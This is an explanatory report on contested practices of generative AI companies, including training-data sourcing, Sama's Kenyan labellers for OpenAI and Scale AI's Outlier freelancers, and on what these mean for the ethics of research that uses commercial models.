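# Contested business practices of generative AI companies and the ethics of research that uses their products

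## How commercial language models are made, and how a supplier's conduct can bear on research

Generative AI companies build and sell programs that produce text, images, computer code or sound on request. The best known are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. The company that trains and sells the model is its developer. Researchers in most fields now use these products. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes uses in every phase of a study, from the first ideas and the literature review to data labelling, simulated participants and the final draft.

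Over the same years, writers, workers, customers and rivals have accused the developers of misconduct, including underpaying and surveilling the people who label data, copying books from pirate sites, and treating customers and competitors unfairly. Some accusations have led to very large settlements, while others rest on a single complaint. A researcher who pays for one of these models therefore has to decide whether the supplier's disputed record matters to the work. Most of the disputes arise from one step or another in making the model.

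### Making and selling a model

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe generative AI as a supply chain that begins with people who write, draw and program for their own reasons, long before any company trains a model. Developers need enormous quantities of that work as data, and most of it comes from the web. They use the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved billions of web pages, and also run their own crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically.

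European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data (the text and other material from which a model learns). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, lists Common Crawl, pages that crawlers gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026, and material from partner companies. It also lists individuals' conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, and examples that experienced professionals helped to create. The text alone exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

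Web pages supply the largest part of the training data, and the people who wrote them mostly receive nothing. Copyright protects much of what is on the web, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), and developers routinely train on it. Some publishers and platforms do get paid, under licences whose terms rarely become public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and only IBM named its licensed sources. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers respect it, but the file doesn't cover copies of the same text on other people's sites. Some developers also train on data that others collected. For example, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion used a dataset from LAION, a separate nonprofit.

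Training on this text needs no human teacher at first. The program predicts the next token in a passage, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the model chooses partly at random, and the same question can bring different answers. The main expense is computing power, and the money goes to chip makers, data-centre operators and the developer's own engineers. Training BLOOM, an openly released model from 2022, took three and a half months on 384 specialised chips, at an estimated computing cost of $2 million to $5 million. IBM puts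 the cost of its small Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data. Of the developers that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclose what their main model cost.

After this stage, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers pay people to correct it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with human feedback the dominant technique for this. Workers rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly, but they still need people to do the ranking. Data workers, the people paid to label, write, rate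 or correct such material, also write example answers and try to provoke the model into giving bad ones.

Developers seldom employ these workers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes hiring through "data work platforms" and commits Anthropic to using platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but gives no rate. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), underpaid and insecure workers, mostly outside the rich countries, do the majority of the labour behind AI, usually as nominally independent contractors on sites such as Appen and Microworkers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from micro1, a Silicon Valley platform that recruits credentialed professionals, and finds that they earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, with a premium of 35 to 50 percent for the scarcest expertise and close to zero for routine tasks. These data cover one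 platform and people who already had good jobs, so they are consistent with the Egyptian account. "The workers who trained the model" may therefore mean radiologists or people tagging pictures at home for very little.

Finally, the developer adds instructions and filters that shape what users see, and sells access. Individuals pay for a subscription. Researchers with large jobs more often use the API, an interface that lets a script send text to the model and is billed by use. *Behold Mythos!* gives the June 2026 launch price of Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At that rate, an ecologist who had the model sort 10,000 abstracts of 300 tokens each, with a ten-token label for each, would pay about $35. The developer receives this fee and shares none of it with the people who wrote web pages in the training data or the workers whom a platform paid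 by the task.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A buyer can inspect only what the developer releases. A closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, runs only through the developer's service, and the developer withholds the weights and training data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on their own machines, where it stays the same and no prompt goes back to the developer. The training data may still be secret. When Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, released an open-weight model in 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation. Fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code, are rare. Barolo gives the example of OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2.

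A developer can publish its training data without having had permission to use it. AI2 released all of Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection behind its first OLMo models, and 85.3 percent of Dolma is web text from Common Crawl. *The Common Pile* instead gathers eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Some models are also built using other companies' models. Vicuna, a free chatbot, is Meta's Llama with further training on logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a researcher who picks it to avoid Meta and OpenAI still relies on the work of both.

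Developers of closed models disclose little about them. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI one of 12 possible points for describing how it acquires data, and Anthropic three. They report that the average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall must come from changes to the questions, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine stayed the same, but the 2025 score is still low. The EU summaries have since added some information. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, had found 39 of them when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) in August, but none named the specific sites that the developer crawls. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives only categories, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

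### Four ways a developer's conduct affects a study

A supplier's conduct can make research results unreliable. Suppose a medical-education group gives a model a published licensing exam and reports that it passed. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the score measures recall as well as competence. Only the developer can check, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed adequately discloses the overlap between training data and tests. Ordinary commercial secrecy can therefore spoil a study even when nobody has been cheated. A developer can also limit the model without notice. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in which Anthropic described reducing Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at building leading language models. A computer scientist who tested Claude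 on such tasks would have measured its restricted performance, not its full ability.

A supplier's handling of data can also expose the people a researcher studies. If a sociologist pastes interviews with undocumented migrants into ChatGPT to sort them by theme, OpenAI then holds words that the migrants had agreed the sociologist could keep, and it may train on them unless the sociologist has opted out. Retention matters even without training. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users had to accept that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days.

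A supplier's conduct may harm the researcher herself. For example, a historian might learn that a developer trained its model on a pirated copy of her monograph, while her department pays the same developer for the subscription she uses to transcribe letters. Even if the transcriptions are excellent and the letter-writers are long dead, she has a grievance as an author. She could have a similar one as a data worker if a platform had underpaid her for rating answers, or as a customer if the service changed its terms after she had built a project on it.

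Complicity, moral responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits, is the hardest case to judge. The ecologist with the 10,000 abstracts has checked a sample of the labels by hand and found them accurate. Her study has no participants, and the developer has taken nothing of hers. But the labels are good partly because badly paid people ranked thousands of answers, and reasonable people disagree about whether her $35 gives her a share in that wrong. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) write in *Ethics Whitepaper* that people who work with language models are complicit in avoidable consequences if they do not reflect on their design decisions. That covers the effects of what researchers build, but not what they owe for harm done before they bought anything.

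These problems need different remedies. Running an open-weight model on the university's own computers would keep the sociologist's transcripts away from any company, but it would not help the people who rated the answers.

Ethics review boards, the committees that approve research on people, usually deal only with the sociologist's kind of problem. In the United States, the federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires them to protect human subjects, meaning living people about whom an investigator gathers information through interaction or from identifiable private records. It also bars boards from considering the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A worker whom a developer's contractor hired two years earlier is not a subject of the ecologist's study. A study of published abstracts has no subjects at all, so the ecologist would normally not need a board's approval.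 The researcher or a purchasing office chooses the supplier. Ungless and colleagues urge researchers to involve review boards, and they count the people who provide the data among a project's stakeholders, a much wider group than the boards' rules cover.

### How strong the evidence is

Charges against developers vary in how well they are supported. The weakest are allegations that nobody independent has yet tested. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2023), authors alleged that OpenAI had trained on books from shadow libraries, websites such as Library Genesis that distribute books and articles without the rights holders' permission. Lee and colleagues point out that the claim rested on circumstantial evidence, because OpenAI had not published its datasets. Such an allegation may be true, but outsiders cannot tell, partly because the training data is secret.

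A press investigation can establish much more when it has documents. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document for workers at the contractor Surge AI who wrote prompts and answers for Claude. It listed sources they could use, such as Harvard and Bloomberg, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including the *New York Times* and Reddit. If the document is genuine, it shows what the instructions were. Tom's Guide attributes them to fear of copyright claims, but that is a guess.

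Companies' own admissions are also good evidence, because a developer has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. OpenAI, for example, says it may train on ChatGPT conversations. Admissions tend to be partial and loosely worded, however, and AIAL complains of phrases such as "may use", which don't show what a company actually did.

A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement, usually with no admission of fault and no decision on who was right. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. The size of the payment suggests the company took the risk of losing seriously, but firms also settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. Any rulings the judge made before the settlement have to be weighed separately.

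A regulator's finding usually carries more weight, because it follows an inquiry in which officials can demand documents and the company can reply. It covers only the law that the regulator enforces, and the company can normally appeal. AIAL's grades for the EU summaries, mostly a C for transparency, are an outside group's judgement, not a regulator's finding. However, AIAL is sharing its results with the EU's AI Office, and enforcement of the summary rule began on 2 August 2026.

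How much a court ruling proves depends on the stage of the case. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so headlines often overstate such rulings. After a trial, the court has decided the disputed facts, subject to appeal. Even then, it has decided only whether the conduct was legal. An author may still consider it wrong to copy a book when the copying qualifies as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

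## Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI

Between November 2021 and March 2022, about three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a *TIME* investigation, reported what OpenAI paid Sama, what Sama paid the workers, and how reading the texts affected them. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

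### How the labels trained a filter

ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, wrote fluently but also produced violent, sexist and racist remarks, because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Cleaning that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI instead paid people to label examples of toxic text, and used the labelled examples to train a second program, a classifier, to recognise similar text. The classifier could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and help remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

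*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier of this kind. It mentions "external annotators" but doesn't name Sama, so outsiders can't tell how many of the labels came from Kenya. The team divided undesired text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for the most severe material, such as sexual content involving minors. Annotators sorted passages according to written instructions, and OpenAI's auditors checked samples of their work. When the two groups disagreed, the team discussed the case and clarified the instructions. The classifier learned from the labels to estimate how likely a new passage was to belong in each category.

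Some of these judgements were hard. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a rape victim later appears to respond willingly. The documents Perrigo saw record no answer.

Undesired text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04 percent of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so annotators reading at random would have spent nearly all their time on harmless text. Markov and colleagues therefore used the current version of the classifier to help choose what people read next, including passages it rated as probably bad and others it was unsure about. Compared with random sampling, this captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples, and it must also have made the annotators' reading far more disturbing.

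### What TIME's evidence supports

Perrigo's evidence on pay is strong because he reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. He also interviewed four of the workers, who all asked for anonymity. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the group, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the senior labellers who checked their work could earn up to $2.

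Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. It said the $12.50 OpenAI paid also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Outsourcing firms do have such costs, and Sama's profit can't be calculated without its accounts, but even the highest wage it gave is less than a third of the fee.

Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have about two minutes per passage to label 250 in a shift, and nearly eight to label 70. Perrigo cites no document that settles the dispute.

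All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read. They were entitled to counselling, but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to keep labelling. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for one-to-one sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts may be partly true, since a demanding quota may leave workers little chance to use the service. The workers' accounts are self-reports, not diagnoses, and four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common the harm was.

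OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure was limited. So OpenAI knew what protection this kind of work requires, but it did not say in its statement that it had checked whether workers received it.

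The labelling work ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI sent instructions covering illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Managers told the workers that the reason was a *TIME* exposé of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. Most of the labellers moved to other work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the project had been a way to provide for their families.

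### Does the comparison with local wages hold?

Companies often defend low pay for outsourced work by comparing it with other local wages. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, who died before the OpenAI contracts, said that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, then $1.52 an hour. Junior labellers took home less than that even when they exceeded every target, and so did workers at the bottom of Sama's own pay range. The comparison makes Sama's pay look slightly worse than it was, because minimum wages are normally stated before tax. Allowing for that, Sama paid its junior labellers close to the legal minimum for a desk job. Unlike receptionists, however, the labellers spent their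 days reading about child abuse, and the bonus for doing so came to less than 40 cents an hour over a month of full-time shifts.

Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford that scores employers, found that Sama's workers in Kenya and Uganda earned more than the statutory minimum and were paid on time. But Sama's lowest salary in Kenya, 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, was below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama said it had based its figure on a recognised method, but its food costs left out workers' dependants. Workers described living "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans. They also reported that compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions sometimes fell outside paid hours. Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork raised this.

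Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, partly because it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier promises. Sama refused access to its sites, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, who were not a representative sample. A missing point means that Fairwork had too little evidence to award it, not that it proved a breach. By then Sama had also stopped doing sensitive text work and content moderation. The results therefore bear on Sama's general claim to pay decently, but they can't settle what the OpenAI teams needed in 2021.

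Janah's argument has some force for a firm with thousands of staff, which might draw teachers or nurses from their jobs by paying far above the local rate, but very little for three dozen people in a city the size of Nairobi. The best evidence for Sama is that the workers objected when the project ended, which suggests they preferred it to their alternatives. But a job can be better than the alternatives and still pay the worker an unfairly small share of the fee, or fail to provide proper care.

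### Lawsuits, unions and a bill on outsourcing

The main Kenyan lawsuits against Sama concern its moderation of Facebook for Meta, and OpenAI is not a defendant in them. Reports often confuse this work with Sama's work for OpenAI. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, for example, discusses the Meta moderators' complaints alongside pay of $2 an hour against a $12 rate, figures that match the OpenAI contract.

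Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging that they used misleading job advertisements to recruit people from Kenya and elsewhere in Africa, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing". *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that another 43 moderators brought a case. *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, describes a suit over the dismissal of more than 180 workers when Sama stopped moderating for Meta in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it as a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The ruling lets the moderators proceed against Meta but does not decide whether their allegations are true. It may also help Kenyan workers who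 try to sue other foreign clients, such as OpenAI.

Two months later the Senate majority leader introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. Under the text in *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), published by Mzalendo, a site that tracks Kenya's parliament, an outsourcing company would have to answer any claim about a worker's contract and could not argue in its defence that another firm had benefited from the work. TechCabal presents this as a way to hold outsourcing firms to account. SOMO objects that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. The wording partly supports both readings, because the bill also defines an employer as the person who signed the contract of service, and a client normally signs no such contract. President William Ruto told a Sama representative in December 2024 that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", which is hard to reconcile with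 a clause that would make Sama liable. The bill reached its third reading in the Senate in August 2025, and Mzalendo records no presidential assent. Fairwork reports that 35 workers have challenged the bill in court.

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the first of its kind in Africa. Kenya also has a Data Labelers Association, which *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes as fighting underpayment for work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, a global network, in late November 2026. Confidentiality clauses often forbid these workers to discuss their jobs, which helps to explain why accounts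 of the work still rely so heavily on four anonymous interviews.

Later claims of psychological harm come mostly from Meta's moderators. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports a suit for about $28 million. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes former Sama staff who say the job did them lasting damage, and reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has called for compensation and tighter regulation. These moderators reviewed images and video, whereas the OpenAI teams read text. Their accounts make lasting harm to the OpenAI teams more plausible but can't establish it.

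Workers can also suffer when a client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a later contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In its statement *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm.

### What a researcher who pays for ChatGPT adds

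A researcher who subscribes to ChatGPT today did not cause the working conditions at Sama in 2021, because Sama delivered its last labels eight months before ChatGPT's release. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to benefit from a past injustice. But a subscription can affect later workers, because it helps to pay for new labelling. Markov and colleagues found that a filter needs fresh samples from real use, and Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes the annotation needed before a system can write an autopsy report. When Perrigo was reporting, OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing firms it used, and a customer who doesn't know the firm can't find out what it pays its workers or what counselling it offers them.

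Researchers also depend on the filter to different degrees. An ecologist sorting abstracts about beetles hardly needs it, but a psychologist who asks teenagers to talk to ChatGPT needs it badly, because without it they might read the kind of text that Sama's workers read. The workers complained about their pay and care, not about the filter itself, so choosing an unfiltered model would not help them and could harm the teenagers.

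The connection is closest when researchers use the filter as their instrument. A political scientist might, for example, count hateful posts with the classifier that OpenAI offers through its API. Her results would then depend on the annotators' judgements and the instructions they followed. They may also contain the classifier's mistakes. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence until OpenAI added 69,000 constructed examples. If she had hired her own coders, readers could reasonably expect her to describe their instructions and pay. She should do the same for the classifier's annotators, even if she can only report that OpenAI does not publish their pay.

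Only OpenAI and Sama can remedy the original wrong, and in the statements that Perrigo quotes neither offered the workers money or treatment. Doubling everyone's take-home pay would cost at most about $32,000 before tax, since $200,000 buys 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Sama's payroll should show whom to pay. Independent clinicians would have to assess who still needs treatment, which could cost much more. For current labellers, OpenAI could write the protections it thought Sama was providing into its contracts, let outsiders inspect them and publish the results. Fairwork asks buyers of data work to do much of this under its certification scheme. A single subscriber has almost no influence over these decisions, but a university that buys access for thousands of people could refuse to sign until OpenAI names its labelling firms and the wages they pay.

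## Freelance trainers on Scale AI's Outlier platform

Unlike Sama's labellers in Nairobi, who worked set shifts for one employer, many of the people who train language models today are freelancers working from home. Outlier, owned by the San Francisco company Scale AI, is one of the largest websites that recruit them. Some of these freelancers are doctoral students and scientists, so a researcher who pays for a model may also have helped to train it. In October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, asked regulators in four EU countries to investigate how Scale AI monitors the freelancers.

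### How Outlier assigns and pays for work

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, new workers submit their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details through a largely automatic process. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers at more than 900,000 but does not give the number who are active. The freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output in subjects such as coding, physics and mathematics.

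noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Scale AI's customers. The complaints themselves cite only Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, points out. Neither list shows which models the freelancers worked on. Often they don't know either, because platforms do not tell them whom the labelling is for, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. Meta is also a part-owner. It bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, for $14.3 billion according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

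The fullest account of how Outlier distributes tasks comes from interviews with 35 European workers by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective whose technical analysis supports union action. They published their report on 15 October 2026, and *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), by the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, describes its findings. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers see at the same time, and a worker has to click on a task to claim it. When the batch runs out, nobody knows when the next will come, and Outlier does not pay for the wait. Workers usually had about 20 minutes per task, and those who overran got half the pay.

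This makes the advertised rate a poor guide to earnings. Suppose a task pays $10 and should take 20 minutes, which matches the $30 an hour that interviewees remembered from Outlier's recruitment campaigns. A worker who waits 40 minutes for the task and then needs 30 minutes to do it properly receives $5 for 70 minutes, a little over $4 an hour. The interviewees earned about €1,200 a month on average, which IrpiMedia says is 30 percent below the cost of living. Their hourly wage can't be calculated from that figure without knowing their hours.

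Finishing a task does not guarantee payment. *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*, by the privacy services company DeleteMe, summarises Outlier's terms. Outlier pays after checking the work, may withhold money while it investigates a violation, and may close an account without notice. It also takes the rights to everything the worker writes, including ideas.

In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, Scale AI defends this system by saying that data work platforms offer "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" to people who choose when and how much they work. Workers can choose when to log in but not when a batch appears, so someone who needs the money has to keep watching the screen.

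### The five complaints in Europe

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Each was on behalf of one worker, with two filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a European headquarters normally deals with a single lead regulator, but Scale AI has no principal place of business in the EU, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. The regulators may take different amounts of time and reach different conclusions.

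Part of each complaint concerns trackers, small programs that advertisers and analytics firms place on websites. DiPLab and Reversing.Works identified 16 monitoring tools on Outlier. The complaints mention up to 19, according to the Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). The Dutch worker recorded the connections a browser made during a session on 22 May 2026. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) lists LinkedIn, Google and the analytics firm Fullstory among the companies contacted. The complaints also name trackers from TikTok and Facebook, and allege that such tools send out the worker's internet address, identifiers and details of the page. If that is right, Meta, a part-owner and customer of Scale AI, also receives data about Scale AI's workers.

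EU law generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Rating chatbot answers does not seem to require a LinkedIn tracker, so this claim probably depends on whether workers gave valid consent.

The session recording is more intrusive. Fullstory sells "session replay", which lets a website's owner watch a recording of a visit. Princeton CITP's *No boundaries* (2017), a study of seven such services including Fullstory, found that they collected precise mouse movements and text the user had not yet submitted, with no visible sign that they were doing so. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged the worker's cursor and keyboard input on Outlier, with network requests every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole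 session. If the recording includes unsubmitted text, Scale AI could see sentences that a worker typed and then deleted.

The complaints also challenge Outlier's identity checks. Workers must send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, a verification firm, and the complaints allege that Persona repeats the checks without explanation. The GDPR forbids companies from using biometric data, such as facial measurements, to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Scale AI has a reason to check, because Outlier pays according to local wages and AlgorithmWatch describes a black market in European accounts, which earn higher rates. A single check at sign-up would not stop a worker from selling the account later. Regulators will have to decide whether less intrusive checks would be enough.

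Finally, four workers say they asked Scale AI for their personal data and got no answer. The GDPR normally requires a company to respond to such a request within a month. This is the easiest allegation to test, because a regulator needs little more than the correspondence. Workers who can't see their data have little chance of contesting a suspension or a refusal to pay.

### Scale AI's reply and its own policies

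Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said that it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

The company's published policies support part of this reply. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, already disclosed tracking technologies and the sharing of personal information with advertising and social networks. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) found that the March 2026 version also covers selfies and facial measurements, which Scale AI may keep for up to two years after a worker's last contact. Scale AI disclosed much of what noyb objects to, but disclosure is not the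 same as valid consent.

Scale AI's position on consent is weaker. Some projects use a separate tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute, and Scale AI told Reuters that workers opt into it and switch it on themselves. However, Popular AI found that Scale AI's notice of 19 August 2026 relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal ground for this monitoring. That ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require the tool. A capture can include other tabs and private messages. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and in severe cases a single capture can lead to suspension or withheld pay.

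The technical evidence comes from the complainants' side, since DiPLab and Reversing.Works helped noyb prepare the case, but any worker with an account could repeat the recording of browser connections. Such a recording shows that the browser contacted LinkedIn, but it can't show whether the worker had already clicked "accept" or what LinkedIn did with the data. Scale AI's consent records could show whether the worker had accepted by then.

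No regulator had ruled when Popular AI reviewed the case on 3 November, and noyb had given no date for a decision. Outlier is not unusual. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring products and found that all of them shared identifying data about workers with outside companies.

### Pay and employment status in the United States

The best-known American evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks.

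Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30 percent were paid for that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages just under $12 an hour. More than half of the respondents were not paid for taking the tests that qualify them for work. Of the 22 people who had worked out their true hourly pay, 73 percent believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

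Former Outlier workers described harsher rules than the halved pay reported in Europe. On some projects, workers got nothing for a task if they ran out of time. One person had two hours to provoke a model into giving a bad answer and would earn nothing if it never gave one. Another was suspended for three months, until a manager who knew the worker stepped in.

The survey can't show how common these problems are, because the organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reached people with grievances more easily than satisfied ones. Outlier classifies its workers as independent contractors, and only 21 contractors in the survey reported a usable wage. Their median was $20.50, above the overall figure, but contractors have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries. The summary also overstates one result by reporting that 87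 percent "regularly" get tasks they lack the training for, when only 46 percent said this happened several times a week or more.

Workers have also sued Scale AI and several similar platforms, represented by the law firm Clarkson, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported, so for now the suits show only that workers dispute their treatment. A central question in such disputes is whether a platform may treat its workers as contractors.

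California, where Scale AI is based, generally presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut that, the company must show that it does not control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person independently runs a business of that kind. Timers and screen captures look like control, and Scale AI sells training data. However, workers choose their hours, and many have other jobs. A ruling that they were employees could entitle them to the minimum wage and to pay for at least some of their waiting time.

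### Doctoral students and scientists as data workers

As models have improved, developers have needed people who can judge harder answers. The news agency AFP reports growing demand for specialised knowledge in mathematics, chemistry and less common languages. Universities are an obvious source of such people. *The Guardian* found graduate students, teachers and librarians among the Outlier workers it interviewed, and most of DiPLab's interviewees had degrees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, who answered an Outlier advertisement in December 2024 because he wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature.

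Outlier has 900,000 freelancers, but nobody has published a count of the academics among them. Evidence on their pay is thin and mixed. Professionals on the rival platform micro1 earned more there than in their main jobs. In the American survey, a worker with a doctorate said that a platform had recruited biologists as experts and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. The worker called the hiring "predatory" because it recruited people whose degrees had not led to jobs. Both accounts may be accurate, since a platform pays extra only when a project needs the expertise.

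An academic physicist who writes an original problem for Outlier signs away the rights to it and may be unable to reuse it in a textbook. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent trainers from describing the work in detail on a CV.

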